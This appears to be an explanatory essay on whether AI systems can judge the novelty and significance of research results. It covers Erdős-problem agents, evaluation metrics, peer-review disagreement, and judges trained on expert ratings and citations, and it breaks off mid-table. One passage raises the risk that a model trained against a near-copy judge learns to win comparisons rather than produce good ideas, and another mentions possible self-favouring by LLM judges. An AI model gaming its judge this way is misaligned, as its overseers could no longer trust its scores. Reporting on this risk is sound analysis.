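# Can AI systems judge the novelty and significance of their own results in specialised fields?

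## What it means to judge a result, and how such judgements are tested

Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, now write mathematical proofs, propose scientific hypotheses and run computer experiments to test them. They produce candidate results much faster than specialists can read them, so somebody or something has to decide which results deserve a specialist's time. The least expensive option is self-evaluation, in which a system judges an output that it, or another copy of the same model, produced. Experiments can test how good these judgements are, but only after researchers define what the system is supposed to judge.

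### Correct, new and significant

A result is correct if it is true, or works as its maker claims. It is novel if it differs in substance from what people already knew, published or not. It is significant to the extent that it changes what a field knows, can do or will work on next. People often don't distinguish between these qualities (a "good paper" usually means some mixture), and this usually does little harm. A mathematician who has spent a year on a problem has normally found out along the way whether someone else has solved it and whether other people consider it important, but an AI system that attempts seven hundred problems in a week has not.

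The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of problems left by Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia solved problem 1089 correctly, but the result was not new. Human checkers later found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled a question of Erdős's. The remark had been in print for more than forty years without anyone connecting it to the problem, which suggests that mathematicians did not urgently need the answer.

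In the same project, Feng and colleagues could not find five of the solutions anywhere in the literature. Those five are new as far as anyone knows, but their experts estimated that none amounts to a research paper and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. Another fifty solutions were technically correct but mathematically pointless, because Aletheia had not proved the statement Erdős had in mind. Sometimes the database or Erdős's own text contained a slip, but more often Aletheia had chosen the wrong accepted meaning of a technical term. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, would not have exposed any of these problems.

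Even experts can find it hard to judge whether a result is new. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 281. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Then a reader of the problem database noticed that the statement follows from a 1936 theorem by Davenport and Erdős, combined with a little-known result of C. A. Rogers. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was still rather different from this older route, so a judge could reasonably call the result either new or not new. Anyone who builds a test of novelty has to decide in advance whether a new argument for a known fact counts.

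People judge novelty mostly by comparison. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) read the reviews of 182 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers tended to check for themselves how a paper related to earlier work, rather than take its authors' word for it. They also looked for comparisons that the authors had left out and tried to separate a better implementation from a new idea. All of this requires knowledge of earlier work, so a judge without access to the literature will struggle to do it.

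Significance has no equivalent procedure. Feng and colleagues hold that only expert mathematicians can assess it accurately, even when a non-mathematician or a proof checker can establish that the proof is correct. A test can avoid this difficulty by having an expert judge significance beforehand. For Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of problems open as of August 2026, Bloom picked 68 of 652 problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty, and Lean checks whether a system has resolved one. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the 68. This result measures how well Astra solves problems that an expert considers worth solving, but not whether it could have picked out those problems itself.

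### New to whom

The philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between two kinds of creativity explains much of the confusion about AI discoveries. In Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), an idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who came up with it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else in history has had it before either. Her example, in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), is of schoolchildren who come up with ideas by themselves that have been in textbooks for years. A teacher would be right to be impressed by such an idea, but a journal editor would reject it because it is already known.

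Novelty in research means historical novelty, which is always provisional because an idea is new only so far as anyone knows. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts kept searching.

Even psychological novelty is hard to establish for a language model. A child who has not opened the textbook cannot have copied from it, but Aletheia's training data may well have included the 1981 paper, or something that drew on it. Feng and colleagues read through the logs of its reasoning and found no sign that it had lifted the solution from the literature, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the idea during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The solution to problem 1089 may therefore not have been new even to Aletheia. When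 a model reports no memory of having seen a result, that is weak evidence that the result is new to the model and almost no evidence that it is new to mathematics.

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden (1998) also predicted that it would be harder to automate the evaluation of new ideas than their generation. She later explained that a computer can combine familiar concepts endlessly, but that picking out the interesting combinations takes rich knowledge of the world, which the programs of 2009 lacked. That explanation is much weaker now that models are trained on enormous amounts of text, but her prediction could still be right.

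### Where a system judges its own work

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, use the phrase "full-stack AI scientist" for systems that propose hypotheses, test them by experiment, criticise existing claims and write up the results as a paper. Such a system usually generates many ideas or solutions, scores them itself, discards most and reports the rest. Readers generally don't learn how many candidates there were or which ones it discarded.

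The Aletheia project's agent includes a verifier that reads candidate solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose and decides whether they are correct. The agent returned 212 potentially correct responses to 700 Erdős problems. Human graders could not settle 12 of these, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 turned out to have solutions already in the literature.

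The verifier spared a small team from reading another 488 attempts, even though less than a third of its approvals were right. The team could not have graded everything, so it is hard to know how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. Such a rejection may lose a discovery and leaves no trace, whereas an expert who spends an afternoon on a false approval will notice the error. The slowest stage came after the mathematics was done. Feng and colleagues spent most of their effort finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, and the verifier did not help with either task.

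### How a test scores a judge

Measuring how well a system judges novelty requires items, reference answers (usually from experts) and a way to collect the system's verdicts. In pointwise judgement, the system scores one item alone, as reviewers do for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 review form, whose scale ran from 10 for a seminal paper down to 1 for one that is "trivial or wrong". The lowest score covers both insignificant and incorrect papers, so a model that learns to predict such scores will also conflate the two.

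In pairwise judgement, the system sees two items and chooses the better one. This removes the problem of some scorers being harsher than others, and it gives a clear baseline, since random guessing gets half the pairs right on average. But it doesn't show whether either item is any good, because one is chosen even when both are worthless.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of work. Researchers use LLM judges both as the system being tested and as the tool for testing. Afzal and colleagues did both. They built a system in which GPT-4.1 retrieves related papers and assesses the novelty of a submission. To evaluate the system, they had GPT-4.1 condense the human reviewers' scattered remarks into a reference assessment, and then decide whether the system's assessment agreed with it. GPT-4.1 judged that the two agreed in 75.3% of cases. The same reviews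 had also informed the design of the prompts. These choices don't make the figure wrong, but it depends heavily on one model, and an LLM judge's verdicts can vary even when the work being judged stays the same.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference. It is the most natural measure, but one of the most misleading for novelty, because new results are rare. For example, a research system could produce 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are new, and a judge could be right about 80% of the new ones and 80% of the old ones.

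| | Judge flags it as new | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really new | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not new | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 230 outputs as new, but only 40 of them (17%) are. On a test set with equal numbers of new and old items, the same judge, with the same 80% accuracy, would be right about 80% of its flags. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of outputs that are really new.

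The Decoder reports that the success rate in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, was one to two per cent early in 2026, so 5% is not a pessimistic assumption. If 1% of outputs were new, the same judge would flag 206 out of 1,000 and be right about eight. For half its flags to be correct in the 5% case, while still catching 40 of the 50 new results, it would have to correctly identify about 96% of the old results as old, instead of 80%. Running a second judge with the same error rates over the 230 flagged items would leave 32 new and 38 old results, raising the share of correct flags from 17% to 46%. But this calculation assumes that the two judges err independently, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model with the same gaps in what they have read.

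Macro-F1 gives new and "not new" results equal weight, however rare the new ones are. It starts from precision, the share of a judge's "new" flags that are right (here 17%), and recall, the share of the new results that it catches (here 80%). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.29. The same calculation for the "not new" verdicts gives 0.88, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.58. A judge that answers "not new" every time has higher accuracy than this one (95% against 80%) but a lower macro-F1 (0.49 against 0.58).

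Kappa also corrects for lucky agreement. It is 0 when judge and expert agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that compares ideas with retrieved papers and reached an accuracy of 0.81 on 32 ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement a little over half the time. With only 32 ideas, a couple of changed verdicts would move the result noticeably.

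When verdicts are given as scores, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of machine-learning research competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had a Spearman correlation of −0.06 with how well the method performed. A high novelty score was therefore no guide to whether a method worked, though Zhang and colleagues add that this does not show the novelty ratings to be mistaken.

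A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the results it calls 70% likely to be new, about 70% are. A judge can rank results well and still be badly calibrated. Human researchers can be badly calibrated even about their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the acceptance rate was about 26%.

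### How often people agree

All these measures compare a model's verdicts with human ones, so they are only as reliable as the human verdicts. A model's agreement with people is meaningful only when compared with the human agreement baseline, which is how often qualified people agree with one another on the same judgement.

The best-known evidence comes from the same conference, NeurIPS. In 2021 its organisers duplicated 10% of submissions at random and sent the copies to two independent committees, which did not know the papers were duplicated. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23%. One committee rejected half the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. The committees' average final scores had a correlation of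 0.586, so one committee's scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The first such experiment, in 2014, had a similar result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that its two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers.

Many of the papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper, which may have increased it. But the committees agreed even less on which papers to single out for talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common, barely better than chance. That choice takes account of interest to a broad audience, so it is the closest the experiment comes to a judgement of significance.

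A model that matches one committee's decisions 77% of the time agrees with it as often as the other committee did, so marking the model down for the remaining 23% would be unfair. But the committees accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so a program that rejected every paper would also have matched them about 77% of the time. Testers can't reasonably ask for more agreement than the human baseline, but a model could reach that baseline without judging the papers at all.

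Decisions to accept a paper also depend on correctness, clarity and taste, as well as novelty and significance, and some of the 2021 splits arose because one committee had found close prior work or a faulty proof that the other had missed. For novelty alone, Afzal and colleagues estimated that human reviewers' conclusions agreed 62.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for their own system, though they used GPT-4.1 to judge agreement. The people who supply the reference answers disagree often enough that a model could outscore them on a benchmark and still judge novelty poorly.

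### Four views

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some think that models can learn to judge novelty and significance from records of what experts preferred and what later work built on. Others think that current models lack this judgement, even when their verdicts sound fluent. A third group would replace the model's opinion with an outside check, such as a program that scores a solution, a proof checker or an experiment. A fourth holds that only a research community can supply the judgement, because a result becomes significant through what other researchers do with it.

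## The case that models can learn to judge research

Researchers who think that models can learn to judge research start from the choices experts have already made. A referee gives a paper a score, a scientist cites one paper and ignores another, and a prize committee picks a winner. Each choice reflects a view of what is worth knowing, even if the expert couldn't put that view into words. A model can learn from these choices without anyone writing the criteria down, much as doctoral students pick up a supervisor's taste without hearing it defined.

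A single choice is weak evidence, because experts often disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did. But experts agree more often than they would by chance, and a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of choices, so individual whims largely cancel out. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, connect this idea with the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1757 that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They add that good scientific taste takes years of research to acquire, and that even experienced researchers have it in only a few specialised fields, so a model with the same taste could look at results that no specialist has time to read.

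If this view is right, a trained model should agree with experts about work it has never seen, and do so more often than an untrained model. Several groups tested this in 2026.

### Learning from comparisons

The Bradley-Terry method, which statisticians introduced in 1952, turns choices between pairs into scores for single items. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

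P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is 0.8 higher, A wins 69% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, A wins 88% of the time.

In its original form, the method can score only items that somebody has already compared. A reward model removes this limit. It is a language model that reads an item and outputs a score, and it learns from pairs in which an expert has chosen a winner. Suppose it scores A 0.8 above B. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, based on these scores, of the expert's choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the expert chose A and 1.17 if the expert chose B. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty. After repeating this for thousands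 of pairs, the model can score a hypothesis that no expert has read.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions. Like any pairwise judge, a reward model of this kind only ranks candidates. To find out whether even the best one is new or significant, someone has to compare it with results whose novelty and significance experts already agree on.

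### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected what they describe as the largest set of expert ratings of AI-generated ideas so far. They began with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the research question and its background from each preprint. One example question is why borrowers who are jointly liable for their loans repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. Bao and colleagues then prompted 26 models to propose hypotheses, without showing them the preprints' own hypotheses.

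They then sent five of the proposed hypotheses to an author of the preprint. Of the 112,101 scientists they invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete rating sets. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also recorded how willing they would be to adopt it. These scientists had recently written a paper on the same question, so better-qualified judges would be hard to find.

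Untrained models did poorly at predicting the ratings. Bao and colleagues gave the scientists' rubric to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality, so even the best accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The models gave most hypotheses a score slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling them to use the extreme scores where appropriate raised the standard deviation by just 0.33 points.

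The same weakness shows up in pairwise tests. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 pairs in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis above the other. When they compared the scores each model had given the hypotheses separately, Deep Research picked the more novel one in 43% of pairs and Gemini in 30%. Both did worse than chance because they often gave the two hypotheses the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. When the models had to choose between the two directly, Deep Research was right about novelty in 61% of cases, DeepSeek R1 in 55% and Gemini in 53%. But their answers changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question, so it's unclear how much judgement these figures reflect.

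Bao and colleagues then used the Bradley-Terry method to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the scientists' preferences. They trained it only on pairs that were consecutive in each scientist's ranking of five hypotheses. When they added pairs whose outcome follows from the others, the model got about 90% of its training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones, a sign that it was memorising answers. They also increased the penalty for pairs with a large gap between the scientist's ratings. At the setting that worked best in biology, if a scientist had rated one hypothesis two points higher than another, the model also had to score it two points higher just to reduce the penalty to that of a coin toss. This stretches the scores, so a difference of 0.8 no longer means a 69% chance of winning.

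On held-out pairs, the biology version agreed with the scientists on novelty 69% of the time, on feasibility 62% and on probability 67%. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%. Three leading reward models trained on more general human preferences scored between 47% and 51% on novelty. The two versions had a much smaller advantage over Deep Research's direct choices, but their answers don't depend on the order of the hypotheses.

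Specialised training helped where there were enough ratings. In biology, which supplied 68% of the preprints, the specialised model was right about novelty 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a single model covering all fields. In chemistry, which supplied 3%, the specialised model did worse than the general one (60% against 63%). Bao and colleagues infer that fields share a core of judgement and add tastes of their own. If so, the taste of a small field will be the hardest for a model to learn, because few people are available to rate its research.

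However, the rubric for the novelty ratings covered only how far a hypothesis went beyond the background supplied with it. In one of its examples, about why students in urban schools do worse in science, a hypothesis about class size counts as less novel because the background already mentions class size. A hypothesis could therefore get a high score even if another group had tested it years earlier. An author who knew of that work might well give a lower score, but the rubric didn't require a search. The ratings are closer to Boden's psychological novelty, applied to a well-informed reader, than to her historical novelty.

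The trained model is also given the scientist's own hypothesis before it scores the others. Scientists tended to rate ideas that resembled their own as less novel, so the model could get some pairs right just by picking the idea less like the scientist's. None of the seven other novelty measures that Bao and colleagues tested uses this rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the 69% comes from it.

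Nobody in the survey rated significance directly. The closest measure is willingness to adopt a hypothesis, which the reward model didn't learn to predict. Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for quality ratings. These preferences may be sensible for people with limited time and funding, but a model that learned from them would favour safe and familiar work. An AI system that screens thousands of candidates at low cost has less reason to be cautious.

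### What the 61% figure means

Bao and colleagues compare their results with human agreement, which they estimated from the reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. When one reviewer's score favoured one of two papers from the same conference, another reviewer's score favoured the same paper 61.0% of the time. Their biology model reached 69% on novelty, but this does not by itself show that the model judges research better than human reviewers do.

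The two figures don't support that conclusion because they come from different tasks. Conference reviewers give a whole paper one overall score, while the model judges only the novelty of a hypothesis, usually one to three sentences long. Most of the conferences are in computer science, whereas Bao and colleagues' survey covered biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.

Differences in reviewers' strictness also affect the conference data more than the survey. In the conference data, the "first reviewer" of one paper is usually a different person from the "first reviewer" of another, so one comparison can involve four people. A single generous reviewer can then reverse the result, even if all four would agree about which paper is better. In the survey, one scientist rated both hypotheses, so a generous scientist raised both scores without changing their order. Bao and colleagues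 acknowledge that the 61% probably understates human agreement, and they call it a floor that any reliable model should exceed.

Since experts disagree so often, 69% may still be a good result. To find out whether the model does better than another biologist would, Bao and colleagues would need a second biologist to rate the same hypotheses as the first. They could then see whether the model or the second biologist agrees more closely with the first.

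### Learning from citations

Citations are a free alternative to ratings, which are expensive to collect. Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024 and built 720,341 pairs from them. The two papers in each pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, but one has at least eight more citations than the other. The gap is also at least 30% of the higher count. They trained a family of models called Scientific Judge on these pairs.

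They trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley-Terry method. The model reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no guidance on what good reasoning about a paper looks like. It attempts each pair eight times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

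In the tests, Tong and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3%, so much of its later improvement must have come from learning to ignore the order. The larger models had less to gain in this way. These are the results for the version that Tong and colleagues built on Qwen3-30B:

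| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from another preprint server | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

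The papers from 2025 are an important test because they appeared after the training period. Some might still have been in the data Alibaba used to build the original model, so Tong and colleagues separately analysed 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after that model's release. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, about the same gain as before. The model can't have memorised the reception of papers that did not yet exist, so it must have learned something about which abstracts later attract citations.

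Some of what the model learns carries over to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a separate version only on computer science, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The full version gained 5.6 percentage points in biology, but that amounts to only nine more correct answers on 160 pairs. The gains outside the training fields are smaller than those within them, but they suggest that the model learns something general about what researchers value.

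The test based on review scores is easier than the 88.5% figure suggests. Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores and left out the papers reviewers disagreed on most. The typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can separate the best submissions from the worst may still fail on the many papers in between, which human reviewers also struggle to judge.

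GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training in citations, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained Qwen model got only 11 more pairs right per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the view that models can learn the judgement from text, since a large model seems to learn much of it from ordinary training. But it also suggests that special training matters mostly for smaller models.

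### Other kinds of impact

A result can be significant without attracting many citations, for instance if engineers use it in a product. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 215,928 pairs from 19 fields that covers seven kinds of impact: citations, awards, references in patents, media attention, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, dataset downloads, and model downloads.

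Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of all seven kinds of impact. Its average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 68.5%, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini at 64.2%. When they trained a separate model for each kind, the average was only 63.2%. Training on one kind therefore seems to help a model judge the others, as one would expect if they all partly reflect the same underlying quality. The model trained on all seven reached 83.7% on awards but only 64.0% on patents, which depend on markets and other circumstances that an abstract doesn't reveal.

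The award results look impressive, particularly for the Nobel Prize, but they may partly reflect what the models remember about famous work. Zhu and colleagues paired each prize-winning paper with another paper by the same scientist, so a model could not succeed by recognising a famous name. The trained models picked the winner in 89.8% of these pairs. Untrained models did so in 73.7%, perhaps partly because Nobel-winning work is widely discussed in the texts from which models learn. Zhu and colleagues argue that training would have helped little if the models had only memorised the answers. This argument is not conclusive, because training could also teach a model to make better use of what it remembers. They acknowledge that their benchmark partly measures recognition of famous work, and that a proper forecasting test would need papers published after each model was trained.

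### Whose taste?

All these models learn a single ranking from the choices of many people. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single ranking hides real differences between researchers. They worked mainly in quantum research, where few public reviews exist, and asked seven researchers to make 15 comparisons each between proposed research directions.

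Their system first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The scores are the same for everyone, but each researcher weights the criteria differently. For example, if proposal A scores two points higher than B on novelty, two points lower on generality and the same on everything else, a researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality 0.3 prefers A, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 > 0. A researcher with those two weights swapped prefers B. The system starts with weights that fit researchers in general and adjusts them for each person as they compare proposals. It can also add rules for preferences that depend on context, which fixed weights can't capture.

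Fan and colleagues also use evidence that appears only after a project is under way. During training, a "teacher" model uses later papers, citations and reactions to identify why a "student" model misjudged a proposal. It then rewrites the student's scoring instructions, which might, for example, require more support for claims of novelty. A check removes any instruction that gives away the outcome, and the system keeps the new version only if it improves results on other proposals. The student then uses the revised instructions to judge new proposals, without any information about the future.

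With only 15 comparisons per person, the system could capture opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals. In a separate trial, its personalised rankings more often highlighted proposals that users then chose to examine, refine or pursue. This would help a researcher with a long list of AI-generated ideas, but it does not test whether those ideas are significant. If two researchers disagree about which proposal would change their field more, a system that reproduces both preferences does not show who is right.

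### Do citations measure significance?

The main objection to Scientific Judge is that citations measure attention. Researchers cite work they have heard of, on currently popular topics, and they often cite a paper because it is convenient. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly picks the more cited of two machine-learning papers from July 2025. Its reasoning covers the topic's relevance, wider research trends and "citation momentum". It has only titles, abstracts and dates, so it can't check whether either method works.

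Citations are a rough guide to research quality. Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, notes that they mainly reflect influence on other scholars, and reflect little of a work's rigour, originality or benefit to society. He compared citations with the results of the UK's 2021 national research assessment, in which experts scored work for originality, significance and rigour. The scores of individual articles no longer exist, so he gave each of 107,212 articles the average score of the department that submitted it. Citation rates from early 2021 had a correlation of 0.223 with these averages, while scores from ChatGPT 4o, which was given only the title and abstract, had a correlation of 0.420. ChatGPT's scores also did better than citation rates from late 2024 in 21 of 34 fields.

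The comparison uses a department's average as a crude proxy for the quality of one article, and ChatGPT may have recognised work from strong departments. But if the result is even roughly right, a model not trained for the task may already be closer to expert opinion than citations are, which weakens the case for training a judge on citations. Citations would then be most useful as a large, inexpensive supplement to expert ratings.

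Timing is a more serious problem, because some important work goes unrecognised for decades. Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance appeared in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the sum of its expected citations in every year after publication, with no end date. That definition would give Mendel full credit, but they can count only the citations a paper already has. For the papers from 2025, they used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the papers were about seven to 19 months old. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict early success. Tong and colleagues list papers with delayed impact among their study's limitations.

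The delay tends to be longer for highly novel papers. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied research articles from 2001 and measured their novelty by whether they cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be in the top 1% by citations in the long run. A judge that learns from early citations could therefore learn to mark down the work that later turns out to matter most. The study's measure captures only one kind of novelty, but AI systems can produce unusual combinations in large numbers.

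Tong and colleagues reply that their model has learned more than which authors are well known and which topics are popular. They tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same quarter of a year, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these tests, roughly as much as on the others. The author's reputation and the popularity of a broad topic therefore can't explain most of what the model learned. The ICLR results support the same conclusion, since reviewers score a paper by reading it, not by counting its citations.

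These controls address the part of the objection about famous authors and popular topics, but not the part about timing, because the matched pairs also rely on citations to date. The test on news and social media is also ambiguous. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that the model's judgement applies beyond citations. But if citations measure attention, critics would also expect training on citations to make a model better at predicting online attention.

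Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that the models' accuracy holds over longer periods. Their citation pairs use papers published between 2001 and 2020, with citations counted up to mid-2025, so the oldest papers had more than two decades to gather citations. The models were about as accurate on old papers as on recent ones. However, each paper needed at least ten citations, which excludes work that researchers are still ignoring, and the models may have learned about the older papers' success during training.

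The evidence therefore supports using these judges to help find results that many researchers will want to read in the next year or two. A laboratory that used them to discard everything else would risk losing unusual results that take longer to appreciate.

### Judging what models produce

Researchers have mostly not tested these judges on results produced by the same model, which matters for AI systems that need to judge their own work. Scientific Judge learned from arXiv papers, and Zhu and colleagues' models learned from papers, code and datasets, almost all of them produced by people. Researchers usually discard their worst ideas before writing an abstract, so the training data included little of the unfiltered output that the judges would have to sort for an AI system.

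Bao and colleagues come closer, because models generated all the hypotheses in their survey. But Qwen3-14B, the model they trained as a judge, generated none of them. Both o4-mini Deep Research and a version of DeepSeek R1 generated hypotheses and acted as untrained judges, so each must have judged some of its own ideas. Bao and colleagues report only overall figures for these judges, so we can't tell whether the models treated their own ideas differently.

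Tong and colleagues did use a judge on closely related models when training a second family, Scientific Thinker. Each Thinker model reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea as a title and abstract. It wrote eight proposals for each paper, the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge compared every pair, and training favoured the proposals that won most often. The smaller Thinker model comes from the same Qwen3-4B family as the judge, so this is nearly self-evaluation. A model trained this way may learn to write proposals that win the judge's comparisons, whether or not the ideas are good. Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about human researchers, who could start tailoring their writing to a model if it influenced funding or promotion.

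A panel of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then compared the Thinker models' ideas with those of the same models before training, and chose the larger Thinker model's ideas 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the judge, the panel still chose the new ideas 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations.

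The larger Thinker model also won 61.0% of its contests against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. All three rivals were on the panel that judged these contests, so any bias towards their own ideas could have affected the results. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it identified the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs on their main benchmark. But those papers reported completed research, whereas the Thinker models' abstracts describe research that nobody has carried out. Tong and colleagues did not test any of the ideas by experiment.

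## The case that current models cannot judge novelty

Tong and colleagues used three language models to judge whether Scientific Thinker's ideas had improved. Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use LLM judges this way and report the scores as evidence that the ideas are novel. Critics think these scores depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the ideas. If rephrasing the question makes a model reverse its verdict on the same two ideas, the verdict is weak evidence about the ideas.

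The criticism concerns models not specifically trained to judge research, so it is compatible with the evidence that such training helps. Bao and colleagues themselves found that untrained models' scores correlated only weakly with scientists' scores. But most systems that generate ideas still use untrained judges, so it matters how unreliable those judges are.

### Six judges, one change at a time

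Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They first had Claude Opus 4.6 read reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and extract passages in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

The novel group contained 154 papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The conference had accepted all of them, with average ratings in the top tenth for their research areas. The less novel group contained 145 papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised, and the conference had rejected all of them with ratings in the bottom tenth. The reviews came out in November 2025, after every judge's training data ended, so no judge could have memorised them.

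The judges saw only abstracts, from which Opus 4.6 had removed experimental results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote 154 abstracts for its own ideas. Its prompt named a research area and asked for a novel idea, and the model had one attempt and no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that all of these ideas were less novel than the papers in the novel group.

They tested six models as judges. The standard prompt told the model to act as a senior reviewer, gave criteria for novelty and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of familiar methods. In pointwise tests, the model judged each idea three times and the majority verdict counted. In pairwise tests, it compared a novel paper with a less novel paper, or with a generated idea, from the same research area. It did so six times, three in each order, and an even split counted as a tie. These are the results with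 the standard prompt:

| Judge | Single ideas, all human-written (macro-F1) | Single ideas, half generated (macro-F1) | Pairs, both human-written (% right) | Pairs, one generated (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
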